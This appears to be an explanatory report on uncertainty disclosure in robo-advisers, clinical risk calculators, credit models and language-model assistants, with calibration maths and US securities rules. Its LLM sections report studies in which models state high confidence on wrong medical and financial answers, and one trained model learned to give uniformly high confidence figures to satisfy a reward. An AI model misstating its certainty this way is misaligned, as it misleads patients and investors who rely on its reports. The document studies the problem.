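# Disclosure rules for uncertainty in automated financial and medical advice

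## What it means for automated advice to disclose uncertainty

Automated advice is a recommendation, estimate or decision that software works out from data about a person. Robo-advisers use an algorithm to recommend or manage investments with little or no human contact. Clinical decision support (CDS) software makes recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Credit models estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a loan, and lenders approve or refuse applications partly on that basis.

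These tools produce estimates, which can be wrong. An uncertainty disclosure is any statement, required or voluntary, that tells a user how wrong an automated output may be. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom decide which disclosures firms must make, in what words and to whom. They have mostly written these rules for one kind of tool at a time, and the rules differ a good deal. People now also ask general-purpose assistants, the chatbots built on large language models, about health and money.

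### Three tools and what they put on the screen

Suppose a customer enters her savings, contributions and expected spending into a retirement planner, and it reports a 72% chance of reaching her goal. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, calls such a program an investment analysis tool. Its *Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* defines this as interactive software that uses simulation and statistics to present the likelihood of investment outcomes. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the software generates, say, 1,000 possible market histories, runs the customer's plan through each, and counts the runs in which the money lasts. Here it lasted in 720. According to Retirement Researcher's *What Retirement Planning Tools Get Right and What They Miss*, a run usually counts as a success whether it ends with one dollar or millions. The New York State Deferred Compensation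 Plan, which runs a retirement plan for public employees, shows its members a single figure of this kind, and the gauge in its *My Income & Retirement Planner overview* reads 97%.

The medical example is PREVENT, a set of equations for doctors that the American Heart Association released in 2023. The equations estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and a few other facts. The association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* gives an example in which 4 out of 100 people like the patient will develop the disease within ten years, and 23 out of 100 within thirty. Doctors use the ten-year risk to decide on treatment, and US guidelines recommend drugs for mildly raised blood pressure once that risk reaches 7.5%.

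The credit model's output looks quite different to the applicant, who sees only a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes a sample letter for lenders to copy, *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022). It explains that a scoring system assigns numerical values to the items in an application, and that the applicant's "did not score a sufficient number of points". The lender had an estimate of her default risk but turned it into a yes or a no before telling her anything.

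### Where the doubt comes from

Automated advice can mislead because of chance in the outcome, error in the model, or missing or wrong input data. These causes are worth distinguishing because their remedies have little in common.

Even if the planner's 72% is exactly right, the customer cannot know whether her own future is one of the 72 or one of the 28. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that a doctor cannot tell whether a patient with a 30% risk of dying within five years is among the 30 who will die or the 70 who will not. A lender using a credit model whose probabilities were exactly right would also refuse some people who would have repaid. This uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric uncertainty, and Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) explain in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that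 more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

Credit adds a complication because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so economists have to estimate this indirectly. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses refused applicants' other debts, such as car loans, as a stand-in.

Model error (epistemic uncertainty) is doubt about the estimate itself. Riley and colleagues suggest asking how much a prediction would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of patients of the same size. They used the same method to build two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. For one patient, the estimated risk of death from the model built on 500 patients was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

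Even with large samples, uncertainty remains because developers have to choose what goes into the model. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used the records of 3.8 million patients in English primary care to build several versions of QRISK, the heart-risk model that British doctors use. They varied the risk factors, allowed for the fall in heart disease over time, and changed how they filled gaps in the records. Among women whose risk was 9–10% under the standard version, the middle 95% of estimates from the fullest version ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%, on both sides of the 10% threshold for offering a statin in England. In the United States, White (2025), in *PREVENT Risk Calculator for Cardiovascular Disease*, lists a tendency to overestimate risk among the limitations of the calculator that preceded PREVENT,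 so switching calculators could change a patient's estimate even if their health stayed the same.

Retirement planning tools involve equally debatable modelling choices. The investment firm Fidelity bases its simulations on market returns since 1926, and for foreign shares before 1970 it substitutes the S&P 500, an index of American companies (*Detailed Methodology*, 2026). That may be a sensible way to fill the gap, but another firm could fill it differently and get a result other than 72%. The Society of Actuaries (2019) recommends trying several tools and looking for a common trend.

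Advice can also be uncertain because facts about the person are unverified or missing. Fidelity does not verify retirement income that customers enter by hand. When it cannot classify a holding, such as cryptocurrency kept at another institution, it spreads the value proportionally across the customer's other assets and warns that the analysis becomes less predictive as the unclassified share grows. Among medical tools, PREVENT's calculator gives no estimate when a required value is missing or out of range, according to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas the QRISK calculator, as Pate and colleagues describe it, fills in the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. With QRISK, a patient who has never had a cholesterol test therefore gets a number that looks as reliable as anyone else's.

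In credit, missing data may be the largest problem of the three. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used US credit score predicts default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of it. Some people have no score. The CFPB (2025) distinguishes adults with no credit record from those whose record is too thin or too old to score. MortgagePoint's *CFPB Updates Data on Credit Invisibles* gives the bureau's estimates that 2.7% of adults had no record in December 2020 and 87.5% had a scored one, so about one in ten had a record that could not be scored.

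These categories overlap somewhat. Bhatt and colleagues class the uncertainty from an unreliable medical test as aleatoric, because a better test would reduce it but studying more patients would not. Bad input data still deserves its own heading for the person who gets the advice, because she can often fix it by taking the test or correcting the record, whereas she cannot repair the model and nobody can remove chance.

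A headline probability reflects only the uncertainty due to chance. The planner's 72% is calculated as if the model and the data were both right, and a reader can't tell from the figure whether they are.

### Forms of disclosure, and two ways to do without

Disclosures come in three forms. A fixed warning is the same sentence shown with every output. A system-level statement describes how a tool performs across many cases, such as its error rate in a validation study. A case-level statement concerns one output and can be a probability, a range, or a note that input data are missing. Some of the tick-boxes on Fannie Mae's *Adverse Action Form*, a sample refusal letter from the company that buys home loans from US lenders, are case-level notes, such as the one for a credit history that the lender could not verify.

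The table gives an example of each form for each tool. The entries in italics are invented; the rest paraphrase the named source or come from the examples above.

| | Retirement planner | Heart-risk tool | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning | FINRA: projections are hypothetical and do not guarantee future results | *This estimate does not replace a clinician's judgement* | *A credit score is an estimate and can be wrong* |
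| System-level statement | *Of past customers who saw a figure near 70%, 64% reached their goal* | American Heart Association: predicted risk closely matches observed risk across racial and ethnic groups | Blattner and Nelson: the score predicts default 7–9% less well for some groups |
| Case-level statement | 72% chance; *we could not classify 15% of your holdings* | 4 out of 100 people like this patient | Fannie Mae: we could not verify your credit history |

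Fixed warnings are easy to provide, but because they are true of every output, they give no information about any particular one. FINRA's sentence appears almost word for word on Fidelity's planner and in TIAA's *Retirement Profile overview*, and a customer with a 97% chance reads the same warning as one with a 40% chance.

A system-level statement is informative, but its value depends on how closely the user resembles the people in the study. The American Heart Association validated PREVENT on US adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease, and advises caution when using it abroad. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of some of this software describe their validation results so that clinicians can judge how the tool may perform on their own patients. Good average performance can also hide a lot of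 variation in individual results. All the versions of QRISK that Pate and colleagues built scored between 0.86 and 0.87 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect, yet switching between versions moved individual patients across the treatment threshold.

Only a statement about the individual case discloses the uncertainty in that case, and different kinds of statement disclose different sources of it. A probability conveys chance, while a range conveys at least some of the model error. For example, the CRASH calculator, which estimates outcomes after brain injury, reports a 59% risk for one hypothetical patient, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, gives no interval. A note about inputs discloses uncertainty from the data. In one of the FDA's examples, software tracks the daily steps of a patient with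 chronic lung disease and flags days with no reading.

Whether people should see a range around a probability is disputed. Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate one for every clinical model, but they would not show it to every patient by default, because a probability alone is already hard to explain and some patients do not want more detail. Others oppose showing ranges at all. Either way, a confidence figure is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated (answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and has resolution (it separates the cases the tool gets right from those it gets wrong).

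A regulator can also avoid the need for disclosure, for example by forbidding the claim. FINRA's general rule is that brokers' communications "may not predict or project performance", and retirement planners are an exception. A ban protects people from a misleading estimate, but it also leaves them to decide how much to save without one.

The other way is to ask for accuracy and tell the user nothing. US bank supervisors treat banks' internal models roughly this way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice as validating models, usually before first use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and having independent experts challenge them, though it sets no enforceable standard. All of this stays between the bank and its supervisors. The approach can reduce model error and catch bad data, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that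 comes from chance, and it works only if someone with access to the model checks it.

### Who receives the disclosure

Disclosure rules differ most in who must receive the information. Bhatt and colleagues describe a breast cancer tool with three audiences: doctors who make diagnoses, patients who want to understand their diagnoses, and review boards that compare doctors' decisions across hospitals. A validation table may meet the board's needs but be meaningless to the patient.

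The retirement planner addresses the customer directly, while PREVENT's output goes to a clinician, who decides what to tell the patient, including whether a laboratory value was out of range. The American Heart Association suggests the phrase "X out of 100 people like you", along with an explanation that the risk can change. The FDA counts software that gives recommendations to patients as a medical device, but software that gives them to professionals may not count as one if the professional can review the basis for them.

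Credit decisions split the information further. The lender sees the score, the supervisor can see how the bank tested its model, and the applicant gets a refusal with reasons. So the person harmed by an error learns the least about how likely one was. That harm can be large. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores as precise for disadvantaged mortgage applicants as for everyone else would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

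Disclosure to a professional rests on the assumption that she will weigh the software's output against her own judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it, can keep her from doing so. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because no prompt appeared, and it notes that the bias grows when a decision is urgent.

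## How a confidence figure is calculated and checked

The retirement planner's 72% is the share of simulated market histories in which the money lasted. A customer's trust in such a number should depend on the assumptions behind it and on whether anyone has compared similar numbers with actual outcomes.

### Simulating an investment

Suppose a customer has a simpler goal than retirement and wants to know the chance that a lump-sum investment doubles in 20 years. The software has to assume something about yearly returns, for example that each year's log return (the natural logarithm of the year's growth factor) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 12%. Log returns over several years add up, so in each run the software draws 20 of them and sums them. The money has doubled if the total is at least ln 2, about 0.693. The software does this, say, 10,000 times and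 reports the share of successful runs.

This goal is simple enough to check with a formula. The sum of 20 independent draws also follows a bell curve, with mean 20m and standard deviation 0.12 × √20, about 0.537. The chance of doubling is therefore

Φ((20m − ln 2) / (0.12 × √20))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If m is 5%, the fraction comes to 0.57 and the chance is 72%. At 4% the chance is 58%, and at 6% it is 83%. Commercial planners simulate because deposits, withdrawals and taxes make the formula unusable, but their results depend on the assumed return in the same way.

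Simulation adds a small error. With 10,000 runs and a true chance of 72%, the result is typically off by √(0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000), which is under half a percentage point. More runs reduce this error, but they don't reduce an error in the mean return m. If yearly returns vary by 12% around their mean, 50 years of data leave that mean uncertain by about 0.12/√50, or 1.7 percentage points. A historical average of 5% is therefore consistent with a true mean of 3.3% or 6.7%, which would make the chance of doubling 48% or 89%. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point would take 576 years of returns from an unchanging market.

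A single probability can account for doubt about the model without showing that doubt to customers. For example, if a firm averaged over the plausible values of m instead of picking one, the figure on the screen would fall from 72% to about 69%, which customers would be unlikely to read as a warning.

In *The Dangers of Monte Carlo Simulations* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023), Wade Pfau and Massimo Young measured how much a retirement plan's chance of success depends on the assumed stock return, using forecasts that investment firms had supplied to an annual survey. Their example is a 65-year-old with $1 million, 60% of it in stocks, who spends about 4% in the first year and slightly more each year after that. With an assumed stock return of 8.52%, a forecast near the optimistic end of the survey, her chance of still having money at 95 is 87%. With 7.11%, nearer the pessimistic end, it is 78%.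 The adviser in the example treats anything below 80% as unsafe, so the choice between these two forecasts determines whether the client is told her plan is safe. The most extreme stock forecasts in the survey gave 62% and over 95%.

### Risk scores and credit scores

Models that predict illness or default get their probabilities from past cases, commonly through logistic regression. Developers collect records of people whose outcomes they know, and software finds the set of weights, one for each characteristic, that best fits those outcomes. For a new person, the model adds up the weights to a total z and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A loan applicant with a total of −3, for example, has a 4.7% chance of default. If a recent missed payment carries a weight of 0.7, an otherwise identical applicant who missed one has a total of −2.3 and a 9.1% chance. Lenders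 often rescale the total into points, so a credit score can be the same estimate in other units.

The 9.1% describes a group of past applicants with similar totals, about 9 in 100 of whom defaulted. The weights determine who counts as similar, which is why the different versions of QRISK gave the same woman different heart risks.

### Intervals and prediction sets

The ranges that accompany such figures can mean different things. A confidence interval around a tool's accuracy describes how precisely a study measured that accuracy. For example, in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 89% right, with a 95% interval from 87.7% to 90.2%. With 100 questions, the interval would have extended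 about six points either way. Even a narrow interval describes average accuracy on exam questions, so a patient asking about a rare drug interaction learns little from it.

A prediction interval is a range for one outcome. If m is 5%, the investment example has a 95% prediction interval of 0.95 to 7.8 times the original sum, so the interval for $10,000 is $9,500 to $78,000. Uncertainty about m widens this to between $7,800 and $94,000. More data on past returns would narrow the range towards $9,500 to $78,000 but no further, because the remaining spread is due to chance.

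These intervals are accurate only to the extent that returns follow a bell curve. Conformal prediction does not assume a particular distribution. It converts the outputs of any model, even a poor one, into sets or ranges that contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to diagnoses, and records of 99 past patients whose true diagnoses are known. The hospital scores each patient as 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model rated that diagnosis unlikely. To produce lists that include the true diagnosis 90% of the time, the hospital takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new patient. If the model gives pneumonia 60%, bronchitis 25%, heart failure 10% and a lung clot 5%, the clinician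 sees pneumonia and bronchitis.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists are longer. For numeric outcomes, such as a blood pressure reading, developers estimate a lower and an upper limit, then widen or narrow the range until it contains the chosen share of past cases.

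However, the 90% is an average over patients. If 10% of patients have rare conditions, a tool could reach 90% by covering 45% of them and 95% of patients with common conditions. The argument also fails if new patients differ from the old ones. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that the two groups are alike fragile in practice, partly because clinicians change how they work once they have the tool.

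Their own method partly addresses both problems. The clinician first writes a shortlist of diagnoses, and the software uses one threshold to remove items and another to add missing ones. This gives separate guarantees for cases where the shortlist contained the correct diagnosis and cases where it did not. A second version adjusts the thresholds after each case, which helps only where the correct diagnosis becomes known soon enough.

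### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Researchers can check calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and results, for any tool that attaches probabilities to its outputs. They usually summarize it with the expected calibration error. To calculate this, they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on how researchers draw the bins, a choice they rarely justify.

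Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a tool can meet it without showing users which answers to doubt. For example, two tools might each give the right answer in 80 cases out of 100. Tool A attaches 80% confidence to every answer. Tool B attaches 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 95% are right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 57.5% are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A user who rechecks tool B's 40 less confident answers will find 17 of its 20 errors on average, while a user who rechecks 40 of tool A's answers at random will find 8 on average.

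Tool B has resolution, unlike tool A. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Tool A scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and tool B scores about 0.126.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, which *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) describes as a standard tool for measuring medical AI:

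Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the accuracy times the error rate, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for both tools. Neither is miscalibrated, so the whole difference between them comes from tool B's resolution of 0.034. The table adds tool C, which is also right 80% of the time but always reports 98% confidence. The table also includes the AUROC, a common measure of separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

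| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% every time | 95% on 60 answers, 57.5% on 40 | 98% every time |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC (0.5 is no better than chance) | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.126 | 0.192 |

Confidence figures can also mislead even when they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a respondent who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Anyone who takes 99% at face value will think those answers are almost certainly right, when all of them are wrong.

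Brier scores can be compared only when the tools answered the same questions, because harder questions raise every tool's score. A tool that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, which is worse than tool A's score, even though the two are equally well calibrated.

All of these checks need outcomes, which for some tools can take years or decades to arrive. A lender finds out within a few years which borrowers defaulted, but only among the applicants it accepted. A ten-year heart risk takes ten years to check, and a 20-year investment forecast takes 20. A century of market history contains only five separate 20-year periods. Firms can test a planner's method on past data, but overlapping periods share most of their returns, so thousands of such tests provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

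### How a language model produces a confidence figure

A general-purpose assistant has no built-in equivalent of the loan model's 9.1%. Researchers get confidence from a language model in three main ways.

One way to calculate a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks is a natural measure of confidence. The method is less reliable for longer answers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote in five tokens. The model gave the opening "Ant" a low probability, but once it had written that, the rest of the word was almost certain to follow, which raised the average over the five tokens to 0.754.

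Another way to calculate a confidence figure is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. This measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which may differ from how likely that answer is to be true. If the training text discusses a common disease far more often than a rare one with the same symptoms, the model can name the common one every time, even when the patient has the rare one.

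The simplest of the three methods is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates its answer, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "85%", the same way it generates any other text, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the answer changes with the wording of the request. This is the only one of the three measures that ordinary users see.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated percentages on their exam questions, using models from 2024. GPT-3.5's typical stated confidence was 100 out of 100, though it got only about 60% of the questions right. Across the nine models, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51, which is close to useless, to 0.70. For token probabilities it ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, so they contained usable information that the stated percentages left out. Outsiders often cannot use token probabilities because some companies do not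 release them, which is why the researchers had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models.

### Measured calibration, 2025 and 2026

Language models are overconfident on average, but the degree varies widely with the model and the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission exam, and underconfident on easy ones.

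One test is relevant to pensions and life insurance. The models predicted a person's age at death from sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The real chance comes from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the test as a whole, with a calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

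Two benchmarks offer conflicting evidence on whether more reasoning helps. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Calibration errors ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and the paper concludes that extended reasoning hurts calibration. But those two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three reasoning settings. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. This is better evidence that some reasoning helps, at least on questions with a fixed answer.

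The 15 models tested scored from 0.103 (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 0.367 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), where lower is better. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence honestly. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

#### Medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error (0.06), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth on calibration. Calibration error varied more by subject than by model, averaging 0.041 on skin disease and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.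 A single calibration figure for "medicine" would therefore mislead a user asking about prevention.

Exam questions always include a right answer among their options, but patients' questions may not. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the right answer is missing, using 500 questions from the same collection. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. When the right option was replaced with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 81% of the time. The test is somewhat artificial, because the questions contained as much information as before and only the answer had been removed. GPT-5's average confidence also fell to 69%, and about 19% of its answers were wrong with high confidence, against 43% for GPT-4o. Still, its good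 calibration on the original questions did not carry over to the altered ones. Adding a warning to the original questions that details might be missing hardly changed any model's confidence.

Confidence ratings seem less reliable when models assess images. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence from one to five. Each model's average was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence in the same cases (0.05 to 0.18). When the models gave the top rating, Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47%. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

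#### Financial questions

The evidence on finance is thinner. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies a folder of invented credit memos, fund mandates and committee minutes, and asked questions that required combining several documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on every answer, averaging 98.5%, and was right 83% of the time. This result is close to that of tool C in the table above. On answers where Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. With irrelevant documents added, Fable 5's accuracy on such answers fell to 89%, while its confidence stayed about the same.

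Sánchez's test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so some of the measured overconfidence came from grading errors. Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full folder came with at least 80% confidence, and provisional regrading reduced that to about half.

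*ICBCBench* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write reports, on financial questions. Three had calibration errors above 80%, which in practice means they were nearly certain of answers that were mostly wrong. Only six systems combined good accuracy with good calibration. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) covers market forecasts, where a customer might most want an honest probability. Its test keeps later information from the models, but the pilot includes only 33 forecasts on three securities in one trading day, which is enough to check the software but far too few to measure calibration.

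#### Why models are overconfident, and whether training can help

Poor calibration comes partly from training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks before companies train them to follow instructions and please users, and that this later training makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. The two researchers found dozens of test scores but no calibration figures in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included calibration figures.

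Training can also improve a model's confidence figures, but the obvious method, a reward based on the Brier score, has a flaw. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers. The researchers trained one of the models with this reward. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had learned to choose among a few high figures whether it was right or wrong. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics test, while its average confidence dropped by 9.7%.

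Their remedy is a preliminary stage of training. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then pick training examples evenly across the range of targets, so that the model practises giving low figures before the reward applies. On 16 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, this improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed about the same. The benchmarks did not cover medical or financial advice, where a question often has no single right answer to train on.

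## Investment advice: rules on projected returns and on describing the algorithm

FINRA Rule 2210 forbids US brokers to predict or project investment performance in their written communications. Rule 2214 makes an exception for planning tools that carry certain disclosures, which allows a brokerage to show a customer that she has, for example, a 72% chance of reaching a retirement goal. None of those disclosures concerns calibration, so a firm can comply fully without ever comparing its forecasts with what happened to its customers.

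### The US ban and its exceptions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must approve FINRA's rules. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), most of which FINRA wrote, explains that FINRA's ban on projections protects investors who may be unable to understand their limits. The ban covers an email to one customer as well as a brochure.

FINRA reads the ban broadly and counts a target return, such as "this fund aims to earn 8% a year", as a projection. It has taken the same view of some return figures for private funds that still own most of their assets, because those figures depend on estimates of what the assets would sell for.

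One exception lets a savings calculator show that $500 a month grows to about $231,000 in 20 years at 6%, because that is only arithmetic. The exception doesn't cover a calculator that also estimates how likely a 6% return is. Analysts may publish a price target for a share if the target has a reasonable basis and their report discloses the valuation method and the risks. Projections for options must reflect all relevant costs and fees. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, points out the odd result that a bank's analyst could write that a stock was worth $140, but a broker generally could not write that a fund aimed to earn 8%.

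The exception for planning tools dates from 2004. FINRA Rule 2214 requires four disclosures, which must be clear, prominent and written in sentences, so a chart alone would not be enough.

1. The firm must describe the tool's criteria and method, including its limitations and key assumptions. For the retirement planner, this would mean explaining that it simulates 1,000 market histories, what returns it assumes, and that it counts a run as a success even if only one dollar is left.
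2. The firm must explain that results may vary with each use and over time.
3. The firm must describe which investments the tool considers and how it selects them. If the planner favours the brokerage's own funds because the brokerage earns money from selling them, the customer must learn that too, along with the fact that other investments may be as good or better.
4. The firm must display a fixed warning that begins with the word "IMPORTANT" and describes the projections as "hypothetical in nature". The warning adds that they do not reflect actual results and do not guarantee future ones.

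The first disclosure could help a careful reader, but it covers only what the firm assumed, not how much the assumption matters. In Pfau and Young's example, switching between two professional forecasts of stock returns turned a safe plan into an unsafe one. A planner that used the more optimistic forecast and named it would meet the requirement without telling the customer that another forecast could make the plan unsafe. The second disclosure mainly makes readers think of the small error from rerunning a simulation.

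FINRA's advertising department can demand access to any planning tool that retail customers use, and can order the firm to change it or stop offering it. Rule 2214 also leaves the general ban on misleading statements in place, so a planner that gave every customer a 95% chance of success would presumably break the rules. But Rule 2214 sets no standard of accuracy and does not require firms to record how past forecasts turned out. FINRA could challenge a planner's assumptions immediately, but it would need decades of outcomes to prove the probabilities wrong.

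### The new exception for projections and target returns

On 15 October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, which will let brokers state a projected or targeted return for a security, a portfolio or an investment strategy (Release 34-106675, in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* list). The exception takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices* page, and the old ban applies until then.

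FINRA had been trying to make such a change for almost ten years. In 2017 it suggested letting brokers send customers planning illustrations that projected returns for a mix of assets, but not for a single security. In November 2023 it filed a different rule, limited to institutions and certain wealthy or expert investors. SEC staff approved that version in July 2024, but a week later the commission put it on hold for review. FINRA filed a new proposal in February 2026 and amended it in the summer.

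FINRA gives two reasons for the change. First, sophisticated investors ask brokers for projections to test their own views against, and brokers have had to refuse. Second, investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates under a separate rule, may provide projections, so investors have received different information about the same fund depending on whom they asked.

The conditions became looser with each version.

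| | November 2023 filing | February 2026 proposal | Text approved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Institutions and certain wealthy or expert investors | Investors to whose finances and goals the projection is likely to be relevant | Same as February |
| Warning that the figure is hypothetical and not guaranteed | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reasonable basis for the assumptions | Required | Required | No express duty |
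| Records | Support for the assumptions | Support for the assumptions | Source of the figure |
| Whether the figure is net of fees | Required | Required | No express duty |
| Reasons why results may differ | Required | Required | No express duty |
| Information about assumptions, risks and limitations | Required | Required | Required |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the February proposal had also removed an express ban on basing projections on back-tested performance (the returns a strategy would have earned had someone used it in the past). Back-tests are easy to abuse because a firm can try many strategies and show only the best one. If a firm tests 100 unrelated strategies with no real merit, each typically differing from the market by 10 percentage points in any one year, the best will on average have beaten the market by about 8 points a year over ten years through luck.

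#### Why FINRA dropped the express duties

Brokers and fund companies objected that the February text's duty to have a reasonable basis duplicated existing rules, and that a broker selling another firm's fund often cannot get the data behind the fund's projection. Two trade groups added that advisers face no express requirement to explain why results may differ from a projection.

FINRA (2026) accepted most of this in its reply to the comments. Rule 2210 already requires communications to be fair and balanced, to provide a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and to contain no exaggerated or unwarranted forecast. FINRA wrote that it had not found a situation in which a projection without a reasonable basis could meet those standards. It argued that a fixed list of disclosures covering fees and the reasons results may differ might be too narrow, since a particular projection may need different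 disclosures to avoid misleading people. It will not generally expect a broker to verify every assumption behind another firm's projection, but it will expect the broker to evaluate the source and check that the available information supports the figure.

The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents investment funds, strongly supported the amended version. Gayed supports the new exception overall but would have kept the fee disclosure, because a return before fees and a return after fees are different promises. For example, $10,000 growing at 8% a year reaches about $46,600 in 20 years, but if fees take 1.5 points of that 8% each year, the customer ends up with about $35,200.

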